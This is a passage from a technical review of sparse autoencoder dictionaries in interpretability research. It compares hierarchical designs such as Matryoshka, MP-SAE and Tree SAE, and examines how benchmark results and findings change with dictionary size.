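Patch size limits every dictionary described so far. An element can't be larger than its patch, and a patch can cut off a larger pattern. Some of the curved contours in the tenfold dictionary, for example, may be large blobs cut off at the patch border. Training on much larger patches took too much computation in 2000, when *Learning Sparse Image Codes using a Wavelet Pyramid Architecture* (Olshausen, Sallee and Lewicki, 2000) proposed an alternative.

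The model learns a few small wavelet functions and one scaling function, each on a 5 × 5 pixel grid. It places copies of the wavelets across the whole image and uses the scaling function to expand them for the coarser levels, each twice as coarse as the last. It rebuilds an image from the coarsest level to the finest, as a Laplacian pyramid does.

With four wavelets, the model has only 125 function parameters to learn, compared with 262,144 for the 1,024 separate elements of the tenfold dictionary, so it can train on regions of 80 × 80 pixels. Three wavelets give about as many coefficients as pixels, four give a third more, and six give twice as many.

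The learned wavelets were oriented and looked like rotated copies of one another, even though the model requires copies only across position and scale. Going from three wavelets to four made each respond to a narrower range of orientations, but going to six did not narrow the range further. At the same number of bits, the four-wavelet version reached a signal-to-noise ratio of 11.9 decibels, compared with 11.2 for three learned wavelets and 11.4 for a standard wavelet used to compress fingerprints. The 0.5-decibel gain over the standard wavelet means about 11% less squared error. This gain disappeared at stronger compression, probably because rounding the coefficients causes more error when the wavelets overlap.

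In this model, a coarse element has a known relationship to a fine one, which separately trained SAEs lack. The researchers get this relationship by assuming that the same patterns recur at every scale. This assumption is reasonable for varied natural scenery, but Chennubhotla and Jepson think it unlikely to hold for images of a single kind of object. A face, for example, has structure at several scales, but an eye doesn't have the same structure as the whole face.

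## Can one dictionary hold broad and specific features together?

Several SAE designs try to arrange the latents in one dictionary like the levels of a Laplacian pyramid, where the coarsest level is a usable image by itself and each finer level adds detail that the coarser ones lack. The aim is for the dictionary to keep a latent for "dog" even when it also has one for "labrador". If this works, researchers don't have to train a series of dictionaries and then guess how their latents correspond.

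### Matryoshka SAEs

In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues keep the ordinary encoder and decoder and change the loss. The researcher picks a series of sizes *m*₁ < *m*₂ < … < *m*ₙ, where the last is the full dictionary. For each input:

1. The encoder computes one code for the whole dictionary.
2. The decoder reconstructs the input from the first *m*₁ latents alone.
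3. It reconstructs the input again from the first *m*₂ latents, which include the first *m*₁, and so on up to the full dictionary.
4. Training lowers the sum of the squared errors:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big\|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}}-\sum_{i=1}^{m_j} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\Big\|_2^2+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The last term is a standard addition that revives dead latents. The sparsity limit comes from BatchTopK, or from an L1 penalty in the toy experiments.

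The first *m*₁ latents are used in every reconstruction, including one that uses no other latents. Because there are few of them, they work best when they cover patterns that matter on many inputs. The latents in the last group are used only in the full reconstruction, so they can specialise.

Suppose the first prefix contains only the "dog" latent and the second adds "labrador". As before, the two features have perpendicular directions of length 1, and a labrador's activation is (1, 1). The table compares separate latents with absorption, where the "labrador" latent points along the diagonal and the "dog" latent does not activate on labradors.

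| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Activation values (dog, labrador) | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |
| Reconstruction from the first prefix | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Squared error | 1 | 2 |
| Reconstruction from both latents | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Squared error | 0 | 0 |
| **Total error** | **1** | **2** |

An ordinary SAE is trained only on the second reconstruction, where absorption adds no error. In the Matryoshka SAE, absorption adds 1 to the error because the first prefix has nothing left to reconstruct the input with. If each prefix also has its own L1 penalty, as in the toy experiments, absorption reduces the penalty by 1.59λ, so it lowers the total loss only when λ is above 0.63.

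This protection works only if a group boundary separates the two latents. If "dog" and "labrador" are in the same group, every prefix contains both or neither, and the incentive for absorption returns.

### Toy trees and children's stories

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the design on 20 artificial features arranged in a tree, where a child occurred only when its parent did. An ordinary SAE with 20 latents showed absorption, with parent latents staying off whenever a child was present. A Matryoshka SAE of the same size kept the parent latents active, and its decoder directions matched the true ones apart from slight overlap.

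The setup made the task easier for the Matryoshka SAE. The researchers adjusted its penalty during training to match the true average of 1.23 active features, but nobody knows the true average for a language model. They list this adjustment only for the Matryoshka SAE. The data also had 20 dimensions, enough to represent the features without superposition.

Their next test used a four-layer language model trained on simple children's stories. In an ordinary SAE with 300 latents, one latent fires on "she", "her", "girl" and girls' names. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, its counterpart no longer fires on "Lily", which now has its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents has separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", but its latent for female names still fires on both names.

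### Results on Gemma 2 2B

The main evidence comes from a Matryoshka SAE with 65,536 latents, trained on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. Its inner dictionaries had 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 latents. The table compares it with a BatchTopK SAE at an average of 40 active latents.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
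| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The small loss in reconstruction is an expected tradeoff for less splitting and absorption. But when Bussmann and colleagues replaced Gemma's activations with the reconstructions, the language model performed about equally well with either design at higher L0. Composition also fell, judging by how similar each decoder direction was to its nearest neighbour. Training took about 50% longer.

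As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, Matryoshka SAEs improved or stayed level on almost every measure, while other designs often got worse. So large dictionaries don't have to lose broad latents, at least for features like first letters.

Matryoshka SAEs showed no such advantage on a model trained on chess games, where researchers can compare latents with known facts about the board. They did about as well as other designs at low L0 and slightly worse when more than about 150 latents were active. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that 150 active latents is a lot for a model with 512-dimensional activations. Board positions may also have too little hierarchy for the nesting to help much.

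### Choosing the prefixes

The researcher now has to choose several dictionary sizes instead of one. Bussmann and colleagues compared three, five and ten groups. Compared with five groups, using three did less damage to Gemma's predictions but made absorption worse. Using ten improved absorption slightly, but it damaged the predictions much more and made the latents harder to describe. Drawing the group boundaries at random during training worked about as well as fixing them, so the exact sizes don't seem critical. The results also don't point to a natural number of levels.

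Fixed boundaries also leave many parent-child pairs in the same group, where absorption can still occur. In the Gemma dictionary, the last group alone has 34,816 latents, just over half the total. The first-letter test would probably miss absorption within that group, because first letters are common enough to get latents in an early group. Random boundaries would sometimes separate pairs that fixed boundaries keep together.

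Another objection is that small inner dictionaries cause hedging. In the two-prefix example, with one labrador for every four other dogs, the first reconstruction is best when the "dog" latent tilts 13 degrees towards "labrador", as it does in a dictionary with only a "dog" latent. This tilt makes the second reconstruction worse, because it adds error on other dogs that the "labrador" latent can't correct. Ignoring the sparsity penalty, the best compromise is a tilt of about 7 degrees. With five prefixes and a "labrador" latent only in the last group, it is about 11 degrees.

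Giving the inner reconstructions less weight would reduce the tilt but also protect less against absorption. When Bussmann and colleagues weighted each reconstruction by the number of latents it added, Gemma's predictions were about as good as with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, but absorption got worse. They didn't measure hedging directly.

### Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind has since used Matryoshka training for a large public collection of SAEs. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The standard dictionaries have about 16,000 or 256,000 latents, and four layers of each model also have dictionaries of up to about a million. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team added a version of the Matryoshka loss because it had previously reduced absorption.

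The order of the latents also helped with building dictionaries that span several layers. Training these from scratch takes a lot of compute, so McDougall and colleagues started with the first latents from each single-layer SAE. Different layers often had latents for nearly the same concept, so the team skipped any latent that closely matched one already chosen from an earlier layer.

Adopting the method didn't settle whether it works. McDougall and colleagues still list as an open problem whether Matryoshka SAEs help resolve feature splitting.

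### Choosing latents one at a time

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, change the encoder instead of the loss. Their design, MP-SAE, uses matching pursuit, an older algorithm from sparse coding:

1. Project the activation, minus the decoder bias, onto every decoder direction.
2. Activate the latent with the largest projection, using that projection as its value.
3. Subtract its contribution, then repeat the process on the remainder for a set number of steps.

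Matching pursuit avoids the double counting in the earlier reconstruction example, where latents 4 and 5 both responded to the second entry of (3.2, 3.9, 2.0). It first activates latent 4 and subtracts its contribution, leaving (0.18, −0.13, 2.00). The projection onto latent 5 falls from 3.94 to 1.52, so it picks latent 3 next, which has a projection of 2.00. After these two steps, the squared error is 0.048.

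After each subtraction, the remainder is perpendicular to the latent just chosen. This suits a structure that Costa and colleagues call conditional orthogonality, in which directions at different levels of a hierarchy are perpendicular but directions at the same level may overlap. For example, the "dog" direction would be perpendicular to the direction that distinguishes labradors from other dogs, but that second direction could be similar to the one that distinguishes poodles. The assumption comes from work by Park and colleagues on how language models represent categories. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that it may not suit every kind of feature.

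One experiment compared SAE designs on an artificial tree of features with 11 parents, three of which had three children each. The ordinary and BatchTopK SAEs showed absorption. The Matryoshka SAE kept parents and children separate but gave siblings a negative overlap that wasn't in the data. MP-SAE recovered both the parent-child and sibling relationships when siblings overlapped little or moderately, but not when they overlapped strongly.

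Hedging could explain the negative overlap in the Matryoshka SAE. Suppose three breeds have perpendicular directions, and the "dog" latent includes 0.1 of each. To reconstruct a labrador, the "labrador" latent then has to include 0.9 of the labrador direction and −0.1 of each of the other two. The other breed latents follow the same pattern, so any two breed latents have a cosine similarity of about −0.2. The toy result gives the hedging objection some support, although Costa and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

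On four vision models, MP-SAE explained more variance than other designs with the same number of active latents. Researchers can also run more steps after training without increasing the error, whereas a TopK SAE may get worse if they change *k*. But every step compares the remainder with the whole dictionary, so activating 40 latents takes 40 comparisons instead of one. Bricken and colleagues' worry that an SAE might extract information the network can't use also applies to this stronger search. Costa and colleagues see access to such features as an advantage, but better reconstruction doesn't show that the network uses them.

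### Learning the links

Neither a Matryoshka SAE nor an MP-SAE records which latent is the parent of which. Researchers usually look for these links afterwards by checking whether the parent fires whenever the child does. Cao, Nhat and colleagues show in *Tree SAE* that this test, which they call activation coverage, can identify false parents. A latent that fires on 20% of tokens passed the test as the parent of many unrelated latents. Another latent, for times such as "today" and "morning", passed as the parent of one for "Republican" and "Democrat" because it fired weakly on those words too.

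They therefore add a second condition. They train a linear probe to detect when the child fires, and compare the probe's direction **d**\* with both decoder directions:

$$S = \min\left(\mathbf{d}^{*}\!\cdot\mathbf{d}_{\text{child}},\ \mathbf{d}^{*}\!\cdot\mathbf{d}_{\text{parent}}\right)$$

The score is high only if both latents help reconstruct the child's concept. The time latent scores much lower with the political latent than with latents for specific times.

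The score also depends on how the probe finds its direction. In the labrador example, a probe that separates labradors from everything else by the widest possible margin points only along the "labrador" direction. The "dog" latent then scores zero even though the hierarchy is perfect. A probe that uses the difference between average activations gives "dog" a similarity of about 0.62. A low score is therefore weak evidence against a link unless we know what the probe has learned.

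Tree SAE builds the hierarchy into the dictionary. Its latents are arranged in layers, and each has one parent in an earlier layer or is attached to an imaginary root that is always active. A child can be active only if its parent is. The loss sums the reconstruction errors after each layer, as in a Matryoshka SAE.

The links can change during training. At intervals, the algorithm adds up the loss on the inputs where each parent fires and gives more children to parents with larger totals. It assigns children one at a time, each to the parent whose loss per child would be highest. For example, if two parents have totals of 12 and 5 and there are four children, the first parent gets three and the second gets one. The algorithm then moves children that have stopped firing to match this allocation.

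The algorithm assigns a moved latent to its parent because there is error left to explain, before the latent has learned what it will represent there. The links are therefore learned within a design that requires them.

### How the designs compare on GPT-2

Cao and colleagues trained all three designs and an ordinary TopK SAE on GPT-2 Small, each with 24,576 latents.

| | Matryoshka | MP-SAE | Tree SAE |
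|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption and splitting | Less than TopK | More than TopK | Less than TopK |
| Overlap between latents | Less than TopK | More than TopK | Less than TopK |
| Reconstruction | Worse than Tree SAE | Best | Second best |
| Candidate pairs meeting both conditions | Fewer than Tree SAE | Fewer than Tree SAE | Most |

The result for MP-SAE conflicts with its success on toy data. One possible reason is that matching pursuit doesn't stop the dictionary from learning combinations, and it selects them over separate latents once they exist. A labrador's activation has a projection of 1.41 onto the combined "dog plus labrador" direction and 1 onto each separate direction, so the algorithm selects the combined latent, and nothing remains for "dog" to reconstruct. If text activates many more features than the algorithm has steps, learning such latents can lower the training loss.

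Tree SAE leads in the last row on a test that matches its training. Cao and colleagues devised the second condition and designed Tree SAE to satisfy it, and the probe learns the child's concept from the SAE's own activations. The test can identify incoherent pairs, but it can't confirm that the language model represents the two concepts as a hierarchy. Some pairs that Tree SAE links still fail the second condition.

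The rigid structure also leaves Tree SAEs with more dead latents than the other designs. Cao and colleagues doubt that better allocation alone can fix this, and suggest a softer rule for when a child latent may fire.

Tree SAE also restricts each latent to one parent. A latent for Novak Djokovic could reasonably belong under both "tennis" and "Serbia", but if its parent is "tennis", it can't fire on a text about Serbia unless the tennis latent fires too. When Bussmann and colleagues linked latents across ordinary SAEs of increasing size, they found that some had several parents. They kept only the strongest link to make the diagram easier to draw, whereas Tree SAE builds the limit into the dictionary. Matryoshka SAEs avoid the problem because they don't assign parents.

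Other designs spread the hierarchy across several autoencoders. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson et al., 2025) uses a small SAE for general concepts and gives each concept its own smaller autoencoder for the details. Only the autoencoders for active concepts have to run, which saves computation. *From Atoms to Trees* (Luo, Zhan et al., 2026) trains a series of SAEs together with the links between their latents.

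### Is the hierarchy found or imposed?

A nested dictionary will have an inner group whether or not the network has broad features. Latents in that group are trained to reduce error across the dataset, which favours common and strong features. A latent for a very common word could therefore be in the inner group without being the parent of any other latent. One could test for this by training these designs on artificial data with no hierarchy and counting the parent-child pairs found.

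Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* that researchers have no agreed criteria for a meaningful hierarchy, which makes it hard to compare designs rigorously.

The designs also depend on latents that already roughly match features. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained ordinary SAEs on 256 artificial features in 64 dimensions. The features formed 128 parent-child pairs, and in some or all of these the child occurred only with its parent. None of the 200 SAEs in the main experiment recovered all the features, though their reconstructions were almost perfect. Plascencia also trained 3,300 SAEs with a faster method. Of these, 2,200 had enough latents to recover every feature, but none did. Even in the best setting, only 4.6% of features on average had their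 own closely matching latent.

The results were almost as poor when no features were nested, so hierarchy wasn't the main problem. The L1 penalties also left far too many latents active, in some cases nearly half the dictionary, so designs that limit L0 directly might do much better. Plascencia didn't test Matryoshka, MP-SAE or Tree SAE on this data, but doing so would take little compute, since all 3,300 of the faster runs together took about 30 GPU-hours.

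## Which interpretability results change with dictionary size or grouping?

Researchers usually want a dictionary for tasks such as detecting a concept, removing a bias from a classifier or explaining an answer. Changing the latents doesn't always change the results of these tasks. If a "dog" latent splits into ten latents for different breeds, a detector that can use all ten may work as well as before, but a test of only one may fail.

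### Scores at different dictionary sizes

For *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and ran the same tests on all of them. They compared sizes mainly on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. They also tested Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million latents and found largely the same trends.

| Test | What it measures | As the dictionary grows |
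|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the language model predicts text from the SAE's reconstructions | Improves |
| Automated explanation | Whether a description of a latent predicts when it fires | Improves |
| Sparse probing | How well one to five latents detect a labelled concept | Barely changes |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of hazardous biology | Varies mainly by layer |
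| Absorption | Gaps in first-letter latents | Worsens, but only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether deleting a few latents removes a classifier's bias | Worsens for most designs, improves for Matryoshka SAEs |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting one concept's latents leaves other concepts intact | Worsens in Gemma Scope |

Large dictionaries are therefore better for accurate reconstructions or narrow latents that are easy to describe, while small ones are better for capturing a whole concept in a few latents, unless a Matryoshka SAE is available. Karvonen and colleagues trained all their SAEs on the same 500 million tokens, so undertraining may explain some of the larger dictionaries' worse results.

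The finding that probing performance stays flat as the dictionary grows may not extend to rare concepts. The test covers 35 classification tasks on subjects such as professions, languages and product reviews, which are common enough to get latents in a small dictionary. Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts, such as some London boroughs, need a much larger one.

The improvement in automated explanation scores is also limited evidence that the latents are more interpretable. For each latent, a language model reads a description and guesses which of 14 passages activate it. Ten passages are random and four come from text where the latent fires. For a latent too rare to fire in the random passages, answering "no" every time would be right for 10 of the 14 passages, or 71%. SAEs trained on a language model with random weights scored only slightly lower than SAEs trained on the trained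 version. The score is also an average over latents, so ten easily described breed latents score higher than one "dog" latent that misses some dogs, even though a user now has to find all ten.

### How reliable is the decline in concept removal?

SCR starts with a classifier that has learned a misleading correlation. In one version, the training data contain only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier trained to distinguish the professions also learns gender. The test deletes the latents most associated with gender, then measures accuracy on data with every combination of profession and gender. If accuracy rises from 60% to 67%, and a classifier trained on unbiased data reaches 95%, the score is the 7-point gain divided by the original 35-point gap, or 0.2.

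Splitting could lower this score simply because the test deletes a fixed number of latents, 20 in the main results. If gender occupies 20 latents in a small dictionary and 80 in a large one, the test deletes all of them in the small dictionary but only a quarter in the large one. To check this, Karvonen and colleagues varied the number from 5 to 500 and concluded that the decline persists in designs without a hierarchy. But in their detailed results, ordinary ReLU SAEs, which had the lowest scores, also improved with size.

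More seriously, SCR may not measure what it is supposed to. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations with known features and compared their test scores with how well their decoder directions matched those features. For SCR, the rank correlation was +0.65 with ten latents deleted, but −0.31 with 50 and −0.64 with 500, so better SAEs tended to score worse at the two larger settings. Even with ten deletions, an artificial SAE with exactly the right features and activations scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. TPP scores at ten deletions had almost no correlation with the quality of the directions.

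All 35 SAEs had 4,096 latents, so this audit doesn't test the effect of dictionary size. But its results make a lower SCR score poor evidence that a larger dictionary separates concepts less well. The absorption results are better evidence of a drawback to larger dictionaries, because they come from a direct test for a specific failure. Chanin left that test out of the audit for the same reason.

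Chanin also ran each test five times on one Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents, changing only the evaluation's random seed. If *s* is the standard deviation of the five scores, two single runs must differ by at least about 3.93*s* for the difference to be reliable.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with 113 datasets, five latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
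| Automated explanation | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, ten latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Original probing test, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 latents deleted | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| SCR, 500 latents deleted | 0.351 | 0.086 |

On the TPP test, a single run of each of two SAEs can show a difference only if one scores almost twice as high as the other. Training seeds add further noise. Chanin trained four similar kinds of Matryoshka SAE from three seeds each, and only seven of 34 measures could distinguish the four kinds with confidence. When ten latents were deleted, a different kind scored highest on SCR for each seed. Those SAEs differed in their number of nested levels, and a 16-fold change in dictionary size may well be easier to detect. But one SAE per size, scored once, isn't enough to establish a small trend.

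### When one latent holds only part of a concept

Splitting can also cause tests that examine latents one at a time to miss a real function. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) tried to infer what latents do from the model's weights, without running any text through it. They looked at attention, the part of the model that moves information between tokens. Each attention head gives every token a query and a key, and a token takes most of its information from tokens whose keys match its query.

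For each pair of latents, Liu and Deng calculated how strongly the first, acting as a query, would match the second, acting as a key. In head *h* of the next layer, the score is

$$s_{i,j}^{(h)} = \frac{\mathbf{q}_i^{(h)}\cdot\mathbf{k}_j^{(h)}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

where **q**ᵢ and **k**ⱼ are the query and key that the head computes from the two decoder directions, and *d*_head is their length in numbers. A softmax then converts each latent's scores into shares of attention that add up to 1. Liu and Deng call a latent a query specialist if, in at least one head, its ten largest shares total more than 95%.

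Deleting a query specialist typically changed the head's attention 43 to 2,161 times as much as deleting a comparable latent, depending on the model and layer. So the specialists do direct attention, though this doesn't rule out a role for latents below the threshold.

In Gemma 2 9B, 53.8% of latents were query specialists, compared with 9.75% in Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama dictionary is twice as large, with 32,768 latents to Gemma's 16,384, and Liu and Deng suggest that splitting is one reason for the gap. If a larger dictionary splits a latent with direction **x** into two latents with directions α**x** and (1 − α)**x**, their scores are the original latent's scores multiplied by α and 1 − α, respectively.

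The softmax makes the loss much worse because it is exponential. If the original latent scores 10 with one key and 0 with the other 16,383, it gives the matching key 57% of its attention. If splitting halves the score to 5, that share drops to 0.9%. Neither half looks specialised, but their scores still add up to 10 when both are active at full strength.

This derivation omits the normalisation that Liu and Deng apply to each decoder direction before computing its query. Normalising cancels α, so two latents with the same direction would get the same score whatever their lengths. Splitting weakens the scores only if the new latents point in different directions, as breed latents do. If each breed latent has a similarity of 0.71 with the shared "dog" direction, and the head responds only to that direction, the score falls from 10 to 7.1 and the share from 57% to about 7%. Dilution is still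 plausible, but its size depends on the angles between the latents.

The comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from splitting. If doubling the dictionary left the number of specialists unchanged, the percentage would fall from 53.8% to 26.9%, so something else must explain the further drop to 9.75%. Each Llama latent also competes with twice as many others. In the example above, that alone would reduce the share from 57% to 40%, although only a small fraction of latents compete in a real text.

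The models differ in other ways too. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to read tokens and to predict them, while Llama 3.1 uses separate matrices, and Gemma 2 alternates between local and full attention from layer to layer. Llama may also use more of its latents in later layers, which this method doesn't examine. Running the method on Gemma Scope dictionaries of different sizes for a single layer would remove most of these differences.

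Dilution also affects interventions such as steering, in which researchers change a model's output by raising or lowering a latent's activation. If a concept is spread over several latents, changing one gives only part of the effect, and a strength that works for one dictionary may be too weak for another. *SAEBench* has no general steering test, but it includes RAVEL, which measures whether changing latents can make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer that Parisians speak French. The choice of latents is learned, with no fixed limit on their number, so splitting should affect RAVEL less than it affects SCR.

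### Expansion factors in a medical model

In *Med-SegLens*, Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli (2026) applied SAEs to networks that mark tumours in brain scans. They compared expansion factors (their term for overcompleteness) of 8, 16 and 32. The smallest dictionary had broader latents that were harder to interpret. The largest split features further, but many more of its latents were dead. They chose 16 as the best compromise.

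The pattern resembles the one in language models, although the training data are images. But the comparison covers only reconstruction, dead latents and how interpretable the latents seemed. Ahmed and colleagues report their main findings only at a factor of 16. In one experiment, they amplified the most active latents for the 60 scans on which a network did worst. This improved 60% to 71% of cases, depending on the patient group. At a factor of 32, an important latent might have split, so the same intervention could need more latents or a different strength.

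### Grouping latents after training

If a dictionary is too fine for the question, a researcher can group its latents. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did this for attribution graphs, which show how active latents influence one another and the model's answer. Their latents came from a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts a component's output instead of reconstructing its input. When Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph included several latents related to Texas, which the researchers merged into one "supernode".

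Grouping can undo some of the effects of splitting. If a small dictionary has one Texas latent and a large one has seven, each set could form an equivalent Texas supernode, so a conclusion about the group is more likely to hold when dictionary size changes. Absorption makes it harder to decide which latents belong in the group. A latent for Dallas may carry part of the Texas direction, so leaving it out underestimates the role of Texas, while including it mixes the city with the state.

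A supernode also hides differences between its members. If one latent adds 3 to the score for "Austin" and another subtracts 2, their combined influence is 1, the same as for two latents that each add 0.5. The grouped graphs look identical, but deleting the second latent would triple the influence in the first case and halve it in the second.

The researchers decide by hand which latents belong together, using the texts that activate them and their place in the graph. They acknowledge that this is subjective and probably loses information. They also tested groups by intervening on them. When they replaced the Texas group's activity with a California group's, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the group represents the state, but it doesn't confirm which latents belong in it, since a few irrelevant members might not have changed the answer. A stricter check would be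 for two people to group the latents independently and compare the results.

An earlier project looked for larger patterns in the arrangement of the latents. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, studied decoder directions from Gemma Scope and claimed structure at three scales, meaning distances between directions, not dictionary sizes:

- At the smallest scale, they found parallelograms like the one linking "man", "woman", "king" and "queen". These became clearer after the researchers removed directions for distracting properties such as word length.
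- At the middle scale, latents that often fire together were also close together. Latents for mathematics and code formed a region that they compared to a lobe of the brain.
- At the largest scale, the cloud of directions was stretched more along some axes than others, with the variances following a power law.

Later experiments suggest that some of this structure could depend on the dictionary. Peng et al. and Bussmann et al. found that how much the decoder directions had in common varied between dictionaries, though neither group repeated the original measurements. Splitting can also change the overall shape of the cloud, because every latent counts equally. When one San Francisco latent splits into eleven, that region gets about eleven times the weight, even though the network hasn't changed.

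### Checking a result across dictionaries

A researcher who wants to know whether a finding depends on the dictionary could follow four steps:

1. Repeat the whole analysis with at least three dictionary sizes, keeping L0 similar and reporting reconstruction error for each.
2. Train several SAEs from different seeds at each size, and repeat any evaluation that has its own randomness.
3. Test groups of related latents as well as single ones, and vary how the groups are formed.
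4. State the range of sizes, sparsity levels and groupings over which the result holds, and where it fails.

Ahmed and colleagues claim that networks trained on adult and paediatric brain tumours share 58.9% of their latents. They used the same matching criterion as Paulo and Belrose, but required a similarity of at least 0.8 instead of 0.7. They interpret the remaining latents as specific to one group of patients.

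This comparison should first be repeated at expansion factors of 8 and 32, which were already used for the other comparison. It should count only live latents, because the number of dead latents changes with dictionary size and could change the percentage. Latents that died early might still resemble each other and count as shared if both SAEs started from the same random weights, but they would count as specific to one group if the starting weights differed. The threshold of 0.8 should also be varied, since it was chosen as a compromise between stability and coverage.

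Seeds matter even more here. Even with the lower threshold, only 42% of latents matched in Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, which differed only in their seeds. The figure for a medical network may differ. With three seeds and three sizes for each patient group, the researchers would train 18 SAEs. At each size, they could make nine comparisons between adults and children and three within each group. Training the tumour-marking networks from several seeds would show how much they differ for reasons unrelated to the patients.

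The amount of data could also affect the result. The adult collection has 1,251 scans, the paediatric collection has 99, and the sub-Saharan African collection has 60. The adult and sub-Saharan networks shared 43.2% of their latents, which Ahmed and colleagues attribute to differences in scanners and image quality. But Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on less data match a well-trained one less closely. Training another adult network and its SAE on 60 scans would show how much the smaller collection lowered the figure.

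For the third step, the researchers would match groups of latents. If the adult SAE has one latent for swelling around a tumour and the paediatric SAE has three, one-to-one matching leaves at least two of the three unmatched, even if the three together represent the same thing as the one. Comparing the subspaces that the groups span would reveal this overlap.

The researchers could then report the shared percentage as a range across expansion factors of 8 to 32, next to the range for SAEs trained on the same patients. If the second range were also around 59%, the unmatched latents would not be evidence that adults and children differ.

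## Are interpretability findings true only relative to a scale?

Suppose an SAE for a brain-scan network has a latent for swelling around a tumour at an expansion factor of 16, but not at 32. A researcher might call the finding "true at that scale", which could mean any of three things:

- The description depends on scale, because its terms apply only at some levels of detail.
- Its truth depends on scale, because the same sentence is true at one level and false at another.
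- The choice of scale is arbitrary, because only preference favours one level over another.

Temperature depends on scale because it describes many molecules together, but we can't get whatever temperature we like by changing how many we measure. A single air molecule has a speed but no temperature. If we estimate the air's temperature from the speeds of *N* molecules, the typical relative error is √(2/(3*N*)), which is 82% for one molecule, 8% for a hundred and 0.08% for a million. A cubic millimetre of air contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ molecules, so the error is negligible.

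The length of a coastline shows how truth can depend on scale. "This coast is 3,000 kilometres long" may be true with a long ruler and false with a short one, but once we name the ruler, the sentence is either true or false. In the same way, "this dictionary of 768 latents has no latent for 'make sure'" is true whatever other dictionaries contain. Claims about the network itself, such as "the model has a feature for 'make sure'", are harder to assess because they don't mention a dictionary.

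### An ideal set, a practical choice or an artefact?

If Bricken and colleagues are right in their conjecture that there is an idealised set of features, a small dictionary summarises that set, and only the description of the features depends on scale. The best evidence for this view is that dictionaries of different sizes have a similar overall layout. According to Leask and colleagues, Bricken's team projected decoder directions from several dictionaries onto a plane and found latents for related concepts in the same regions. But every dictionary has to fit the same activations, which could produce this similarity even if the dictionaries don't share an underlying list of features.

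Leask and colleagues think no dictionary size is uniquely correct. Researchers had hoped that neurons or attention heads, and later SAE latents, would be the basic units of analysis. Since small dictionaries miss information and large ones contain latents that can be decomposed, they advise trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. They call the choice "subjective", but their advice doesn't make it arbitrary, because a size can still be wrong for a given task.

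The advice works best when the task has its own measure of success, such as accuracy on labelled texts. Researchers can then choose a size on one set of texts and report the result on another, so that they don't mistake a chance high score for a better dictionary. Someone searching for unknown hazards has no such measure, and Leask and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't identify the right size for a given task. A useful dictionary can also misdescribe the network. For example, a "blue square" latent could be the best detector of blue squares even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

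Dorrell, in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, attributes much of the dependence on scale to the sparse autoencoder, whose training objective splits hierarchies whether or not the network represents them. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* supports this for the L1 penalty, and *C$^{2}$R* (2026) argues that TopK has the same bias. Under TopK, though, replacing two latents with one helps only if another latent can use the freed slot to reduce reconstruction error.

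The training objective can explain why a latent splits, but not why the three base64 latents divide along the lines of letters, digits and ASCII. The loss has no term for these categories, so the split must also reflect something in the activations. Dorrell's argument is therefore compatible with the network having real features at several levels of detail. He concludes that researchers need tools to distinguish the structure an SAE imposes from the structure already in the network.

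### Scale-aware interpretability

Greenspan and colleagues accept that descriptions depend on scale but want rules that link one scale to the next. Their February 2026 proposal adapts renormalisation, a family of methods from physics. A renormalisation step first averages over the finest details (coarse-graining), then re-expresses what is left so that it predicts the same large-scale measurements as before.

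A standard textbook example is a row of tiny magnets, each pointing up or down. A number *K* measures how strongly neighbours tend to align. If we average over both states of every second magnet, the remaining magnets form a row of the same kind, with a new strength *K*′:

$$\tanh K' = \tanh^2 K$$

If the strength starts at *K* = 1, it falls to 0.66 after one round and 0.35 after two. Predictions from the coarser row are still correct for the magnets that remain. In the original row, the correlation between magnets four places apart is (tanh 1)⁴, or about 0.34. After two rounds those magnets are neighbours, and their correlation is tanh 0.35, which is also about 0.34.

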